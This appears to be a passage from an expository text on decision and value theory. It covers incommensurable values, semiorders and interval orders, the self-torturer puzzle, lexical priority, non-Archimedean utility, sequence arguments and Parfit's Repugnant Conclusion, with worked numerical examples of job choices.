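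Walasek and Brown's main example is a university that has to choose between two candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown say that no higher standard such as "academic quality" combines research and teaching, so a committee that considers only this pair has to choose based on either research or teaching. Trade-offs are still possible within one covering value, such as teaching. An outgoing personality and conscientiousness both make someone a better teacher, so a lot of one can make up for a slight lack of the other.

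A committee could adopt an exchange rate. If each point for teaching counts as much as 5 points of h-index, the researcher wins by 82 to 75. If each counts as much as 10, the teacher wins by 110 to 102. Walasek and Brown's claim is best taken to mean that nothing in the committee members' minds makes one of these rates correct before they settle on it. That is plausible for many committees, but less so for someone who has traded pay against free time for twenty years and may have developed a fairly stable rate through practice.

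Walasek and Brown concede that they cannot prove that there is no common scale. Instead, they try to show that many puzzling findings are less surprising without one. Economists have a standard defence against this indirect evidence. They treat a utility function as only a convenient summary of what someone chooses, and people may choose as if they were maximising one quantity even if no such quantity exists in the brain. Walasek and Brown reply that choices can be summarised this way only if they are consistent.

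They expect them not to be. Without a common scale, people could fall back on rules that use only the order of the options on each standard, such as picking the option that wins on the most counts. Consider three jobs, D, E and F, with these rankings:

| Standard | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | D | E | F |
| Free time | E | F | D |
| Commute | F | D | E |

D beats E on pay and commute, E beats F on pay and free time, and F beats D on free time and commute. Someone who follows the rule therefore prefers D to E, E to F and F to D, which violates transitivity. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is general. His theorem covers rules that order three or more options using only their rankings on each standard. If such a rule always produces a complete and transitive order, respects unanimous rankings, and compares each pair without regard to the other options,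 then a single standard decides everything.

Multi-attribute utility theory avoids Arrow's result because its scores record how much better one option is on each standard, and its weights make those differences comparable. The dispute is therefore about whether people have stable rates of exchange, and the evidence on consistency is mixed. Gerasimou found that most people chose consistently among gift cards, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every everyday choice involves incommensurable values. But gift cards are an easy case, because people can compare them by how much they would use each one. Halevy and colleagues' participants gave ranges more often for rectangles than for squares, even though they all had area as a common standard.

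## Differences too small to matter

Someone who trades pay for free time at a steady rate may still ignore very small amounts of either. If a free hour each week is worth 2,000 a year to them, half a minute a week is worth about 17 a year, and few people would choose a job over that difference. Yet a complete and transitive ranking implies "virtually perfect discriminating power" (Jamison and Lau, 1973, *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*). A model with a discrimination threshold avoids this implication and otherwise stays close to an ordinary utility function.

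### Luce's cups of coffee

The coffee cup example comes from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). Luce's version has a row of 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 has one cube of sugar, and each cup after it has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The person is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

An ordinary utility function cannot represent this person, because it would have to give the same utility to neighbouring cups, and therefore to all 401. A model can instead let the utilities differ and require a minimum difference for a preference. Suppose each cup's utility is 400 minus its number, and the person prefers one cup to another only if its utility is more than 30 higher.

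| Cups | Difference in utility | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | 20 | None |
| 20 and 40 | 20 | None |
| 0 and 40 | 40 | Cup 0 |

Luce called preferences with this structure a semiorder. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified the definition to three conditions, to which Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, gives these names:

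- **Irreflexivity.** The person does not prefer any option to itself.
- **Intervality.** If the person prefers w to x and y to z, they also prefer w to z or y to x.
- **Semitransitivity.** If the person prefers w to x and x to y, then for any option z, they prefer w to z or z to y.

Semitransitivity holds in the coffee example because two noticeable steps in a row cover more than 60 units, so no cup can be within 30 units of both ends.

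Scott and Suppes proved that preferences over a finite set of options meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u and a fixed positive number δ such that the person prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ.

The fixed threshold can also work when the smallest noticeable change depends on the starting amount. According to Weber's law, from 1834, the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is proportional to the stimulus, so people notice a pinch of sugar in weak coffee but not in syrup. If someone notices any change of more than 10%, a modeller can use the logarithm of the amount of sugar, which turns every 10% change into a step of the same size.

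The proof also shows how to recover an ordinary ranking from such preferences. Scott and Suppes rank x at least as high as y if everything the person prefers to x they also prefer to y, and if they prefer x to everything they prefer y to. This ranking is complete and transitive. For example, the person has no preference between cups 0 and 1, but they prefer cup 0 to cup 31 and do not prefer cup 1 to cup 31. Cup 0 therefore ranks above cup 1. Defenders of a single utility function can accept thresholds with little change to their view, since there is still one scale and the person just doesn't distinguish small differences on it.

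In practice, the recovered order of close neighbours is unreliable, because people do not switch from never noticing a difference to always noticing it at exactly 31 hundredths of a cube. Psychologists usually define the smallest noticeable difference statistically, and Suzuki notes that Luce's theory is a deliberately non-statistical version of the idea.

### Whether a threshold explains the two jobs

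A threshold can look like ambivalence if the modeller improves only one of the options. Suppose the threshold is 1, and jobs A, B and A+ have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The person prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. These answers pass the small improvement test, even though the person has a single scale and no conflict of values.

The width of the salary range over which someone prefers neither job helps to tell the two apart. Someone who notices an extra thousand in salary has a threshold worth less than a thousand. If money matters about equally throughout the range, a threshold alone would leave them without a preference only while A's salary varied by less than 2 thousand, far less than the 35 thousand in the job example.

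An interval order can allow for that width by giving each option a range of values. The person prefers one option to another only if the first option's whole range is above the second's. A semiorder is the special case in which all the ranges have the same length. Different lengths make sense if the person can judge some options more precisely than others. For example, they may know what a salary is worth to them but have only a rough idea of what 20 more free hours would be worth. On a scale set by A's salary, A is a point at 90, A+ is a point at 91, and B is a range from 80 to 115. The person prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them.

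The model fails once the modeller also improves B. The person prefers B+ to B, so the range for B+ must lie entirely above 115. That puts it above A, but the person has no preference between B+ and A.

As with parity, no assignment of ranges fits all four of the person's answers. The answers violate intervality, which every interval order satisfies, so semiorders fail too. Chang gives a quick way to see why no ranges fit. Of any two ranges, one reaches at least as high as the other. To represent an improved version of that option, the modeller has to put its whole range above the original's top, and therefore above the other option's range too.

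This is a further reason to repeat the small improvement test with B. If the person notices both improvements but prefers neither improved option to the original version of the other, no model that assigns each option a range fits.

### Gert's ranges of value

The failure of ranges matters for the theory of value because in 2004 the philosopher Joshua Gert used them to explain parity. Gert gave each item a range of strengths with which someone can rationally prefer it. One item is better than another only if the weakest rational preference for it is stronger than the strongest rational preference for the other. In Gert's example, a week of itching from poison ivy is worse than a day of it, but neither is better or worse than the pain of a dental filling. Ranges can represent this if the filling's range overlaps both of the others.

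Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, objected that Gert had improved only one of the two options. In an example he credits to Sven Danielsson, who published it in 1982, a person compares a trip to Australia with a trip to South Africa, and either trip can come with a $100 bonus. Each trip is better with the bonus than without it, but neither trip with the bonus need be better than the other without it. This is the same pattern as with the two jobs, so no assignment of ranges can represent it.

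Gert's rule requires too much of a small improvement. If the rational strengths of preference for the Australian trip run from 10 to 30, the rule counts the trip with an extra $100 as better only if its whole range is above 30, but the money should move the range to something like 11 to 31. A natural fix is to count one item as better than another when both ends of its range are higher. This fits all four trips if the range for the South African trip is 5 to 35 without the bonus and 6 to 36 with it.

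Rabinowicz gives two reasons to reject the repair. First, it would allow a rational person to have a preference of strength 25 for the plain Australian trip and only 15 for the trip with the $100 bonus, and so to prefer the worse trip. However much someone values the trip, they should value it slightly more with the $100, but separate ranges cannot express that link. Rabinowicz's own account preserves it by considering whole rankings at once. Second, the repaired rule cannot represent some patterns among six items.

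Chang illustrates such a pattern with fruit juice. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par for taste, and a mixture of any two is better than either ingredient but not better than the third juice. Under the repaired rule, two juices are on a par only if one range lies inside the other, so the three ranges must be nested. For example, apple might run from 1 to 9, orange from 2 to 8 and pineapple from 3 to 7. A mixture of apple and pineapple that is better than both must then have a top of at least 9 and a bottom of at least 3. That makes it better than orange juice too, which contradicts the example.

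Gert later accepted that the original model had "serious formal problems" and offered an improved interval model in *Parity, Preference and Puzzlement* (2015). The objection to the original rule also applies to the common modelling practice of scoring each job separately, putting error bars on the scores, and treating overlapping bars as a tie. This practice loses the clear preference for A+ over A whenever their bars overlap, even though the two jobs differ only in pay.

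### The self-torturer

Thresholds also cause problems when someone makes the same small choice many times. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (2012), first published in 1990, describes a person who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through their body. The device has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week the person may experiment freely with the settings and then choose whether to advance the device by one. Each advance earns them $10,000 and is permanent.

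The person cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so moving up one more step for $10,000 always seems worth it. At setting 1,000 they have $10 million and are in such pain that they would give it all back to return to 0. They prefer 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefer 0 to 1,000.

A semiorder alone could not produce this cycle, because if x exceeds y by more than the threshold and y exceeds z by more than the threshold, x also exceeds z by more than the threshold. The cycle arises because the person has a threshold for pain but notices every difference in money. At each step, they treat the small difference in pain as no difference and choose the option with more money.

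Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that at least one pair of neighbouring settings must feel different to the self-torturer, whom they call Alice, even if she never detects the difference by comparing two settings directly. Suppose she repeatedly notes how she feels at each setting. She might report no discomfort 82% of the time and slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10, and 81% and 19% at setting 11. If the percentages were the same for every pair of neighbours, they would also be the same at 0 and 1,000, but at 1,000 she is in agony.

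Voorhoeve and Binmore conclude that Luce's idea of a smallest noticeable difference may apply to two settings compared in isolation but cannot apply to a whole sequence like this one. Their argument does not rule out a revised puzzle from Erik Carlson, in which Alice accepts that some steps hurt slightly more but thinks $10,000 is well worth a slight increase in pain.

They trace this reasoning to a shortcut that Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied, where people ignore any respect in which two options are similar. Suppose three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer ignores differences of 1 and relies on intelligence when both differences are larger. The employer prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but the third to the first because of intelligence. Tversky found that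 people who used the shortcut could be led into such cycles.

Voorhoeve and Binmore think that a rational person would revise their preferences after seeing where the shortcut leads. They could do so by putting a dollar value on the pain at widely spaced settings and estimating the values in between. For example, if the pain at setting n is as bad as losing 12n² dollars, the pain at setting 1,000 is as bad as losing $12 million, but Alice receives only $10 million. She does best to stop at 417, where she is about $2.1 million better off than at setting 0. The next step adds $10,020 worth of pain for $10,000, so it leaves her worse off even if she cannot feel the difference.

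This reply works well for someone who can give pain a monetary value. Other replies take the cycle as given and address what the person should do.

- Quinn thought that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though they will prefer one more step when they get there.
- Duncan MacIntosh, in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), argues that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to act on them. A person who really has them should go all the way to 1,000, since stopping earlier always leaves them with an option they like less than the next one.
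- Chrisoula Andreou holds that people should not end up in a worse "appraisal category" than they could have reached, as Thoma (2024) explains. If setting 1,000 is terrible and some earlier setting is good, the person should stop while their situation is still good, even if no particular setting is the best place to stop.

MacIntosh's conclusion is hard to accept as advice, because the person would gladly undo the whole series. Andreou's rule is more useful to a modeller, since people can often say that a situation is good or terrible even when they cannot put a price on it. The rule also suits more ordinary cases such as procrastination, where one more day's delay never seems to matter but the work does not get done. Money pumps are another example of a series of choices that leaves people worse off, and they can arise even without a threshold.

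### When to use a threshold

A semiorder is a good choice when the options differ along one scale, such as sweetness, loudness or picture quality, and the person overlooks small differences but larger ones determine their preference. An interval order is better when the person judges some options much less precisely than others. Neither represents a priority threshold, which is a minimum level of one good that the person refuses to trade away.

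The modeller should also ask why a small difference does not produce a preference. If the good is an experience, such as the taste of coffee, a difference the person never perceives may not matter to them in a single choice. But people do not value all goods for how they feel. Someone who wants to avoid cancer has a reason to prefer the lower of two radiation doses even if they can feel neither, so a threshold based on what they can feel would misrepresent their values.

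Small differences also count when they add up. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, describes someone walking across a garden's lawn at night despite a "keep off" sign. One walk makes no perceptible difference, but the lawn would be ruined if everyone did the same. Derek Parfit described a much worse case, in which a thousand people each press a button that gives the same thousand victims an imperceptible shock, and together the shocks cause agony. A modeller who rounded the harm of each press down to zero would wrongly get a total of zero. The modeller should therefore add up the effects of each option without rounding, and apply the threshold only when comparing the totals.

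## Minimum levels and goods with absolute priority

People ignore some differences because they are too small, and refuse some trades because they would lose something too important. A parent who won't take a job that leaves fewer than 8 free hours a week notices a higher salary and wants it, but no salary is high enough to make them accept. Priority thresholds like this one vary in strength, and an ordinary utility function can represent some of them but not others.

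### From "good enough" to absolute priority

The weakest rule sets a level that is good enough. Under this rule, which the economist Herbert Simon named "satisficing" in 1956, a person looks through options one at a time and takes the first that meets a set standard. For example, someone might accept the first job that pays at least 60 thousand and leaves at least 15 free hours. People who believe in maximising can explain stopping early as part of the best overall plan, because it saves effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, satisficers think that people can also have a reason to settle for a good-enough option for its own sake, and some regard contentment with a moderate amount as a virtue.

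Satisficing gives neither pay nor free time priority over the other. If the person is indifferent between all acceptable jobs, a utility function that assigns 1 to those jobs and 0 to the rest represents their preferences. If they would take the better of two acceptable jobs offered on the same day, they use the standard only to decide when to stop looking, so it belongs in a model of their search rather than in their utility function.

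In 1986, James Griffin described two stronger rules that do give one good priority over another. There is a "discontinuity" between two goods when enough of one outranks any amount of the other. One good "trumps" another when even the smallest amount of it outranks any amount of the other. The parent's floor of 8 hours falls between these two rules.

| Rule | Applied to pay and free time | Can a utility function represent it? |
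|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Take the first job with at least 60 thousand and 15 free hours | Yes |
| Discontinuity | 20 free hours on modest pay beat any salary with no free time | Yes |
| Floor | Every job with at least 8 free hours beats every job with fewer | Yes, unless the person also refuses every risk of falling below 8 |
| Trumping | Any extra free time, even a second, beats any amount of pay | No, if free time varies continuously |

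A discontinuity is weaker than a floor because it need not forbid any particular small trade. Someone who would choose 20 free hours over any salary with no free time might still give up one of the 20 for enough money. The parent has a floor, and will not go from 8 free hours to 7.9 for any amount of money. But free time does not trump pay for them, because they will trade hours above 8 for more pay.

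To represent the floor, a modeller can score each job between 0 and 1 for pay and free time together, using a formula in which the score rises with pay but never reaches 1. The modeller then adds 1 to the score of every job with at least 8 free hours. Every job that meets the floor therefore scores at least 1, and every job below it scores less than 1.

A good may also have priority only in some circumstances. In an appendix to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's *Millian Superiorities*, Broome and Rabinowicz give the example of nourishment and entertainment. For someone who is short of food, any improvement in nourishment may outrank any change in entertainment, while for someone with plenty of food the reverse may be true. A modeller should therefore ask which good has priority in the person's current circumstances, rather than in general.

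### Why a lexical ordering has no utility function

Trumping leads to a lexical ordering. Suppose someone ranks jobs by free time, which can be any number of hours between 10 and 30, including fractions, and considers pay only to break ties. The classic result that no utility function can represent such an ordering comes from Debreu (1954), *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*. The proof is by contradiction and starts by assuming that such a function, u, exists.

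1. For each amount of free time t, take two jobs with that much free time, one paying 50 thousand and the other 90 thousand. The person prefers the better-paid job, so u(t, 90) is higher than u(t, 50). The numbers between these two utilities form an interval.
2. Now take any larger amount of free time, s. The person prefers every job with s hours to every job with t hours, so u(s, 50) is higher than u(t, 90). The whole interval for s therefore lies above the interval for t, and no two intervals overlap.
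3. Between any two different numbers there is a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Choose one fraction from each interval. Since the intervals do not overlap, every amount of free time gets a different fraction.
4. It is possible to arrange all fractions in a single endless list. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every number between 10 and 30. There are therefore too many amounts of free time for each to have its own fraction, which contradicts step 3.

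The proof depends on free time varying continuously. If employers offer free time only in whole hours, the function u = t + p/(1 + p), where t is hours of free time and p is pay in thousands, represents the same ordering. An extra hour adds 1, and pay adds less than 1 however high it is. Since nobody measures free time with unlimited precision, Debreu's result alone is not a serious obstacle in practice.

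Gambles are a bigger problem. Under this formula, a raise from 50 to 90 thousand adds about 0.0086 to utility, so a person who maximised expected utility would accept the raise even if it came with a 0.8% risk of losing an hour of free time. Someone who gives free time absolute priority would refuse.

A lexical ordering also makes very small differences decisive. If free time has priority over pay, one extra second of it a week ranks a job above others that pay millions more. John Rawls used a lexical ordering in a theory of justice but treated it as an approximation that "cannot be strictly correct", as Broome (2025) recalls in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*.

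### Utilities made of several numbers

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed how to extend expected utility to people who violate continuity but meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions. Each outcome gets a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single number. The modeller calculates the expected value of each entry and compares the results lexically, so the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a more direct derivation of Hausner's theorem. For choices without risk, *The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) showed that such vectors can represent any transitive ordering, whatever the options are.

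Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because they violate the Archimedean principle that enough copies of a small length will exceed any larger length. Suppose that one kind of bad thing always outranks another. One scenario contains 2 of the worse kind and 4 of the milder, and a second contains 1 and 5. Knutsson (2016) writes these as the vectors (−2, −4) and (−1, −5). The first scenario is worse because −2 is lower than −1. Vectors can also be added, so the two scenarios together have the value (−3, −9).

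For the parent, the first entry could be 1 if a job leaves at least 8 free hours and 0 otherwise, and the second could be an ordinary utility for pay and free time. Suppose the parent can have either job A for certain or the excellent job with a one-in-a-million chance of a staffing crisis that would cut their free time to 6 hours. The expected first entry is 1 for job A and 0.999999 for the excellent job, so the parent must take job A, however much better the excellent job is and however small the chance of a crisis.

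Giving up continuity has a serious drawback. Every real job carries some chance of a crisis, and two employers will almost never have exactly the same chance. The parent would then choose between jobs by comparing tiny risks, and the second entry would hardly ever matter. Few people who say they need 8 free hours have this in mind.

Small risks add up, which is a problem for the obvious repair of ignoring risks below some size, such as 1 in 10,000. Someone who ignores a new 1-in-10,000 risk every day for 30 years has about a two-in-three chance of suffering the outcome at least once.

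Vectors still work better than giving the floor infinite value. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that if a prize is infinitely valuable, a 1% chance and a 99% chance of getting it both have infinite expected value, which makes them equally good. With vectors, the 99% chance is better because its first entry is higher.

Dropping continuity also causes problems in game theory. A zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, always has an equilibrium if each player has finitely many options and ordinary utilities. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Fishburn showed in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* that a game with non-Archimedean utilities may have no equilibrium, contrary to the mathematician Robert Thrall's view that such utilities were "perfectly satisfactory for game theory". A player may even lack a strategy that makes their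 worst possible result as good as it can be.

A person can have both a priority threshold and a preference gap. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a theorem for preferences that are continuous over only part of the range of options, and uses Aumann's work to extend it to incomplete preferences. The parent could therefore refuse every job below 8 hours and still be unable to rank jobs A and B, which are both above that threshold.

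### Limiting the total value of the lesser good

A modeller can often keep continuity by capping the total value of the lesser good. Suppose that n headaches have a disvalue of 1 − 0.9ⁿ and torture has a disvalue of 2. The first headache adds 0.1, and each further headache adds 90% as much as the one before. The total approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no number of headaches is as bad as torture.

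| Headaches | Disvalue | Equally bad risk of torture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.81 | 41% |
| 50 | 0.995 | 49.7% |
| Any number | Less than 1 | Less than 50% |

A 40% risk of torture has an expected disvalue of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so 16 headaches are worse than that risk. The model therefore gives torture priority over headaches when both are certain, but lets people accept some risk of torture to avoid headaches. This fits ordinary behaviour, such as crossing a street to pick up a dropped $10 note, better than a lexical ordering does.

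The numbers in the table are implausibly high, but the modeller can change them. Replacing 0.9 with 0.999999 makes one headache as bad as a 1-in-2-million risk of torture. Raising the disvalue of torture to 2,000 means that no number of headaches could justify a risk above 0.05%. To set these numbers, the modeller needs to find out the highest risk of torture a person would accept to avoid one headache, and the highest they would accept to avoid any number of headaches.

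The main objection is that each headache counts for less when there are more of them. In the original example, a headache after 50 others adds only about 0.0005, which makes it as bad as a 0.026% risk of torture instead of a 5% risk. That might be reasonable if one person has all the headaches and gets used to them. But if different people have them, it is hard to see why someone's headache should matter less because 50 strangers have one too.

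### The sequence argument

Critics of priority thresholds argue that a series of small steps makes them implausible. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, gives an example that runs from torture through a terrible disease, a less serious disease, a severe headache and a moderate headache to a mild headache. A full version would have many more steps, so that neighbouring harms were very similar. If enough torture is worse than any number of mild headaches, then somewhere in the series, enough of one harm must be worse than any amount of the next, only slightly milder harm. Critics find this hard to believe and conclude that the claim about torture is false.

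Arrhenius and Rabinowicz worked out what such a series implies. They call one good superior to another if a single instance of it is better than any number of instances of the other, and weakly superior if some number of instances of it are better than any number of instances of the other. These relations roughly match Griffin's trumping and discontinuity, and they apply to harms if "worse" replaces "better".

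If the ranking is complete and transitive, and the first item in a series is weakly superior to the last, then at least one item is weakly superior to the one right after it. The proof works through the series one step at a time.

1. Suppose that 10 cases of torture are worse than any number of mild headaches.
2. Compare torture with its neighbour, the terrible disease. If 10 cases of torture are worse than any number of cases of the disease, there is a break between these neighbours.
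3. If not, completeness implies that some number of cases of the disease, say 1,000, is at least as bad as 10 cases of torture. By transitivity, those 1,000 cases are worse than any number of mild headaches.
4. Repeat the comparison with the disease in place of torture. The series is finite, so there must be a break between some pair of neighbours.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz illustrate how full superiority behaves differently with an example of three goods, where each extra instance of a good adds half as much value as the one before.

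| Good | Value of one | Value of two | Value of three | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Y | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

X is fully superior to Z, because no number of Zs is worth as much as 5. But X is not fully superior to Y, because three Ys are worth more than one X, and Y is not fully superior to Z, because three Zs are worth more than one Y. X is still weakly superior to Y, since two Xs are worth more than any number of Ys, and Y is weakly superior to Z, since two Ys are worth more than any number of Zs.

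The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argued that superiority over a whole series requires superiority at some step, because a superior good must be infinitely better. The example refutes this. Ryberg's conclusion does hold if replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse, but the example breaks that rule. Three Zs (worth 3.5) are better than one Y (worth 3), yet replacing each of two Ys (together worth 4.5) with three Zs gives six Zs, which are worth less than 4.

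It is still disputed whether weak superiority between close neighbours is a problem. Knutsson reports that Arrhenius finds it implausible, while Rabinowicz is not worried by it. The table gives Rabinowicz's position some support. The break between Y and Z there depends on the limits of what large numbers of each are worth, not on a dramatic difference between one Y and one Z, and people have little experience of comparing those limits.

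Preference gaps also weaken the result. Without completeness, the proof shows only that, for some pair of neighbouring goods, no amount of the worse good is better than a certain amount of the better one. The two may be incommensurable.

### Whether there has to be an abrupt break

In *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, Vinding (2020) objects that sequence arguments often confuse a painful stimulus with the experience it causes. One such argument goes from a day of burning at 500 degrees Celsius to 10 days at 490 degrees, 100 days at 480 degrees, and so on, up to 10⁴⁵ days at 50 degrees, which is supposed to be merely uncomfortable. But someone exposed to 50 degrees for that long would eventually suffer intensely. A person can therefore agree that the long exposure is worse than the day of burning and still hold that extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild discomfort.

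Vinding suggests placing the threshold at unbearable suffering, meaning suffering so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. Whether suffering is unbearable depends on its intensity, its duration and the person, so the priority does not begin at a single level of intensity. Unbearability may also come in degrees, in which case there is no sharp line between bearable and unbearable suffering, even though there are clear cases of each.

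This is a good reply to arguments about temperatures, but it does not avoid Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's theorem. A critic can build the series from experiences, each slightly more bearable than the one before. If the ranking of those experiences is complete and transitive, weak superiority must hold between two neighbouring experiences. Vinding would have to give up one of these assumptions, or accept the break and deny that it is abrupt in any troubling sense.

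Knutsson replies by changing the logic instead. In many-valued logic, a statement can be true to any degree from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose ten steps lead from torture to mild headaches, and at each step it is true to degree 0.9 that enough of the milder harm is at least as bad as a given amount of the more serious one. The conclusion about torture and mild headaches then depends on how transitivity works for degrees of truth.

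- If the degrees multiply along the series, it is true to at least degree 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, that enough mild headaches are at least as bad as the torture. It then cannot be completely true that the torture is worse than any number of mild headaches.
- On a weaker version of transitivity, each step can take away another 0.1. After ten steps the guaranteed degree of truth is 0, so the claim about torture can be completely true even though there is no complete break between any two neighbours.

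Knutsson proves that the sequence argument is valid for the multiplying version and several stronger ones, and generally invalid for the weaker version in the example. To Knutsson, most of the versions that make the argument valid seem implausible, though a few might be acceptable. Someone who accepts the multiplying version can still reply that the original claim about torture is true only to a high degree.

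The approach matches the feeling that no single step makes a dramatic difference. But Knutsson leaves open what it means for a statement about value to be true to degree 0.9. Without an answer, a modeller cannot tell which version of transitivity a person's values satisfy.

Other defenders of priority accept a break and explain where it comes from, and Knutsson's earlier overview describes two such views. Justin Klocksiem places the break between discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, and genuine pain, such as a broken bone. Erik Carlson suggests that an excellent life needs several kinds of good, including friendship, knowledge and freedom. Adding more pleasure to a life that contains only pleasure always improves it slightly but never makes it excellent. To become excellent, the life has to gain a new kind of good at some step, and that step need not be small.

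Carlson's idea fits many everyday minimum levels. If the parent needs 8 hours to take their child to a weekly hospital treatment, losing a few of those minutes clearly matters much more than losing a few minutes from 20 hours. If nothing special happens at 8 hours, the parent has probably picked a round number, and the modeller should check whether they would refuse 7.9 hours.

### Parity and the repugnant conclusion

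Derek Parfit used a similar series in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. In population A, everyone has an excellent life. Each later population has a slightly lower quality of life but many more people, which seems to make it better than the one before. Population Z has a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. By transitivity, Z would then be better than A. This result is called the Repugnant Conclusion, and Parfit (2016) looks for ways to resist it in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*

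Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, reduce the argument to transitivity and two other premises. The first is that a large enough increase in population makes up for any slight fall in quality of life. The second is that a finite number of slight falls can lead from any quality of life to any lower one.

Parfit answered that some neighbouring populations are only imprecisely equal. Chang's *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* instead holds that they are on a par. Either way, "better than" does not hold between every pair of neighbours, so transitivity no longer leads from A to Z. Chang thinks a single breaking point would be implausible in a series with very fine steps, and proposes a zone of populations that are on a par with their neighbours.

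Population C must also remain on a par with B however many people C contains. If C would be better than B with ten times as many people, a defender of the argument could enlarge C, enlarge every later population to match, and reach the repugnant conclusion.

Most parity ends when one option improves enough. Jobs A and B, for example, stop being incommensurable once A pays more than 115 thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang accepts this about careers and finds persistent parity generally implausible, but thinks it might occur in a series like Parfit's. *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument* explains how, using Rabinowicz's account of parity as permission to hold opposing preferences. Parity persists if reasonable people may prefer either population, however large C becomes.

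Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) use permitted rankings to explain why the argument is so tempting. They suggest that some populations are only "almost better" than the one before, meaning that nearly all permitted rankings put them ahead. Suppose there are ten steps and ten permitted rankings, and each ranking puts the later population behind the earlier one at a different step. Each step is then an improvement in nine of the ten rankings, but the last population could still be behind the first in all ten. People who mistake "almost better" for "better" make a small error at each step, and these errors can lead them to the much larger one of ranking the last population above the first.

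In this example, each ranking is complete and contains its own break, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's theorem requires. The parity arises because the rankings put the break in different places. This parity makes the break less noticeable but does not remove it.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson think the drawbacks of this solution are too great. They construct another argument for the repugnant conclusion from weaker premises, and claim that Hájek and Rabinowicz can resist it only by giving implausible weight to the badness of inequality. Hájek and Rabinowicz would then have to deny that one population is worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off. Arrhenius and Stefánsson also ask what someone should choose when an option is almost better. If the person should choose that option, a series of such choices could still lead from A to Z.

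Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that vagueness is often the most natural diagnosis of spectrum arguments. Broome replies that a sharp boundary can be just as hard to find as a vague one. In a row of coins where each is heavier than the next by less than any scale can detect, there is an exact point where the coins stop being above average weight, but nobody can identify it.

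Broome goes further and argues that neither vagueness nor parity is needed. Parfit's premise is that, for any population, larger numbers can make up for some small fall in quality. The size of that fall may differ between populations. If quality starts at 100, it might fall to 80, then 70, then 65, and continue to halve its distance to 60 without ever reaching it. Every population in this endless series can be better than the one before, even though no population with a quality of 60 or below is better than A.

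Broome adds that parity can persist only where there is a limit of this kind. Without one, larger numbers would eventually make C better than B. Since the limit already blocks the repugnant conclusion, parity is not needed to block it. Qizilbash makes a related criticism of Parfit, who appealed to both Griffin's discontinuity and imprecise equality and so seems to count the same incommensurability twice.

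The halving series also applies to the parent, who might give up free time in steps from 10 hours to 9, then 8.5, then 8.25, asking for a larger raise each time, and never reach 8. Accepting each of these cuts is no evidence that they would accept 7 hours for enough money. To test the floor, a modeller should use cuts of a fixed size, such as a quarter of an hour, and see whether the parent refuses one of them however large the raise.

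## Using a set of utility functions in place of one

A set of utility functions is the main tool for modelling why someone cannot rank jobs A and B, which priority thresholds do not explain. The person prefers one job to the other only if every function in the set ranks it higher. If the functions rank the jobs differently, the person has no preference between them.

### The two jobs with a range of rates

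Suppose someone thinks that a weekly free hour is worth at least 1 thousand a year and at most 3 thousand, and cannot narrow the range any further. Each rate k from 1 to 3 gives a utility function,

u = pay + k × free hours,

and the set contains all of them. Job A scores 90 + 10k and job B scores 50 + 30k, so A leads when k is below 2 and B leads when it is above 2.

| Job | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Score at k = 3 |
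|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| A+ | 101 | 111 | 121 |
| B | 80 | 110 | 140 |
| B+ | 81 | 111 | 141 |

Raising A's salary by 1 thousand barely moves the crossing point, so the person still has no preference. For them to prefer A, it must score higher than B even at k = 3, where B is now 20 ahead, and that takes a raise of more than 20 thousand. They prefer B once A's salary falls by more than 20 thousand. They therefore have no preference while A pays between 70 and 110 thousand.

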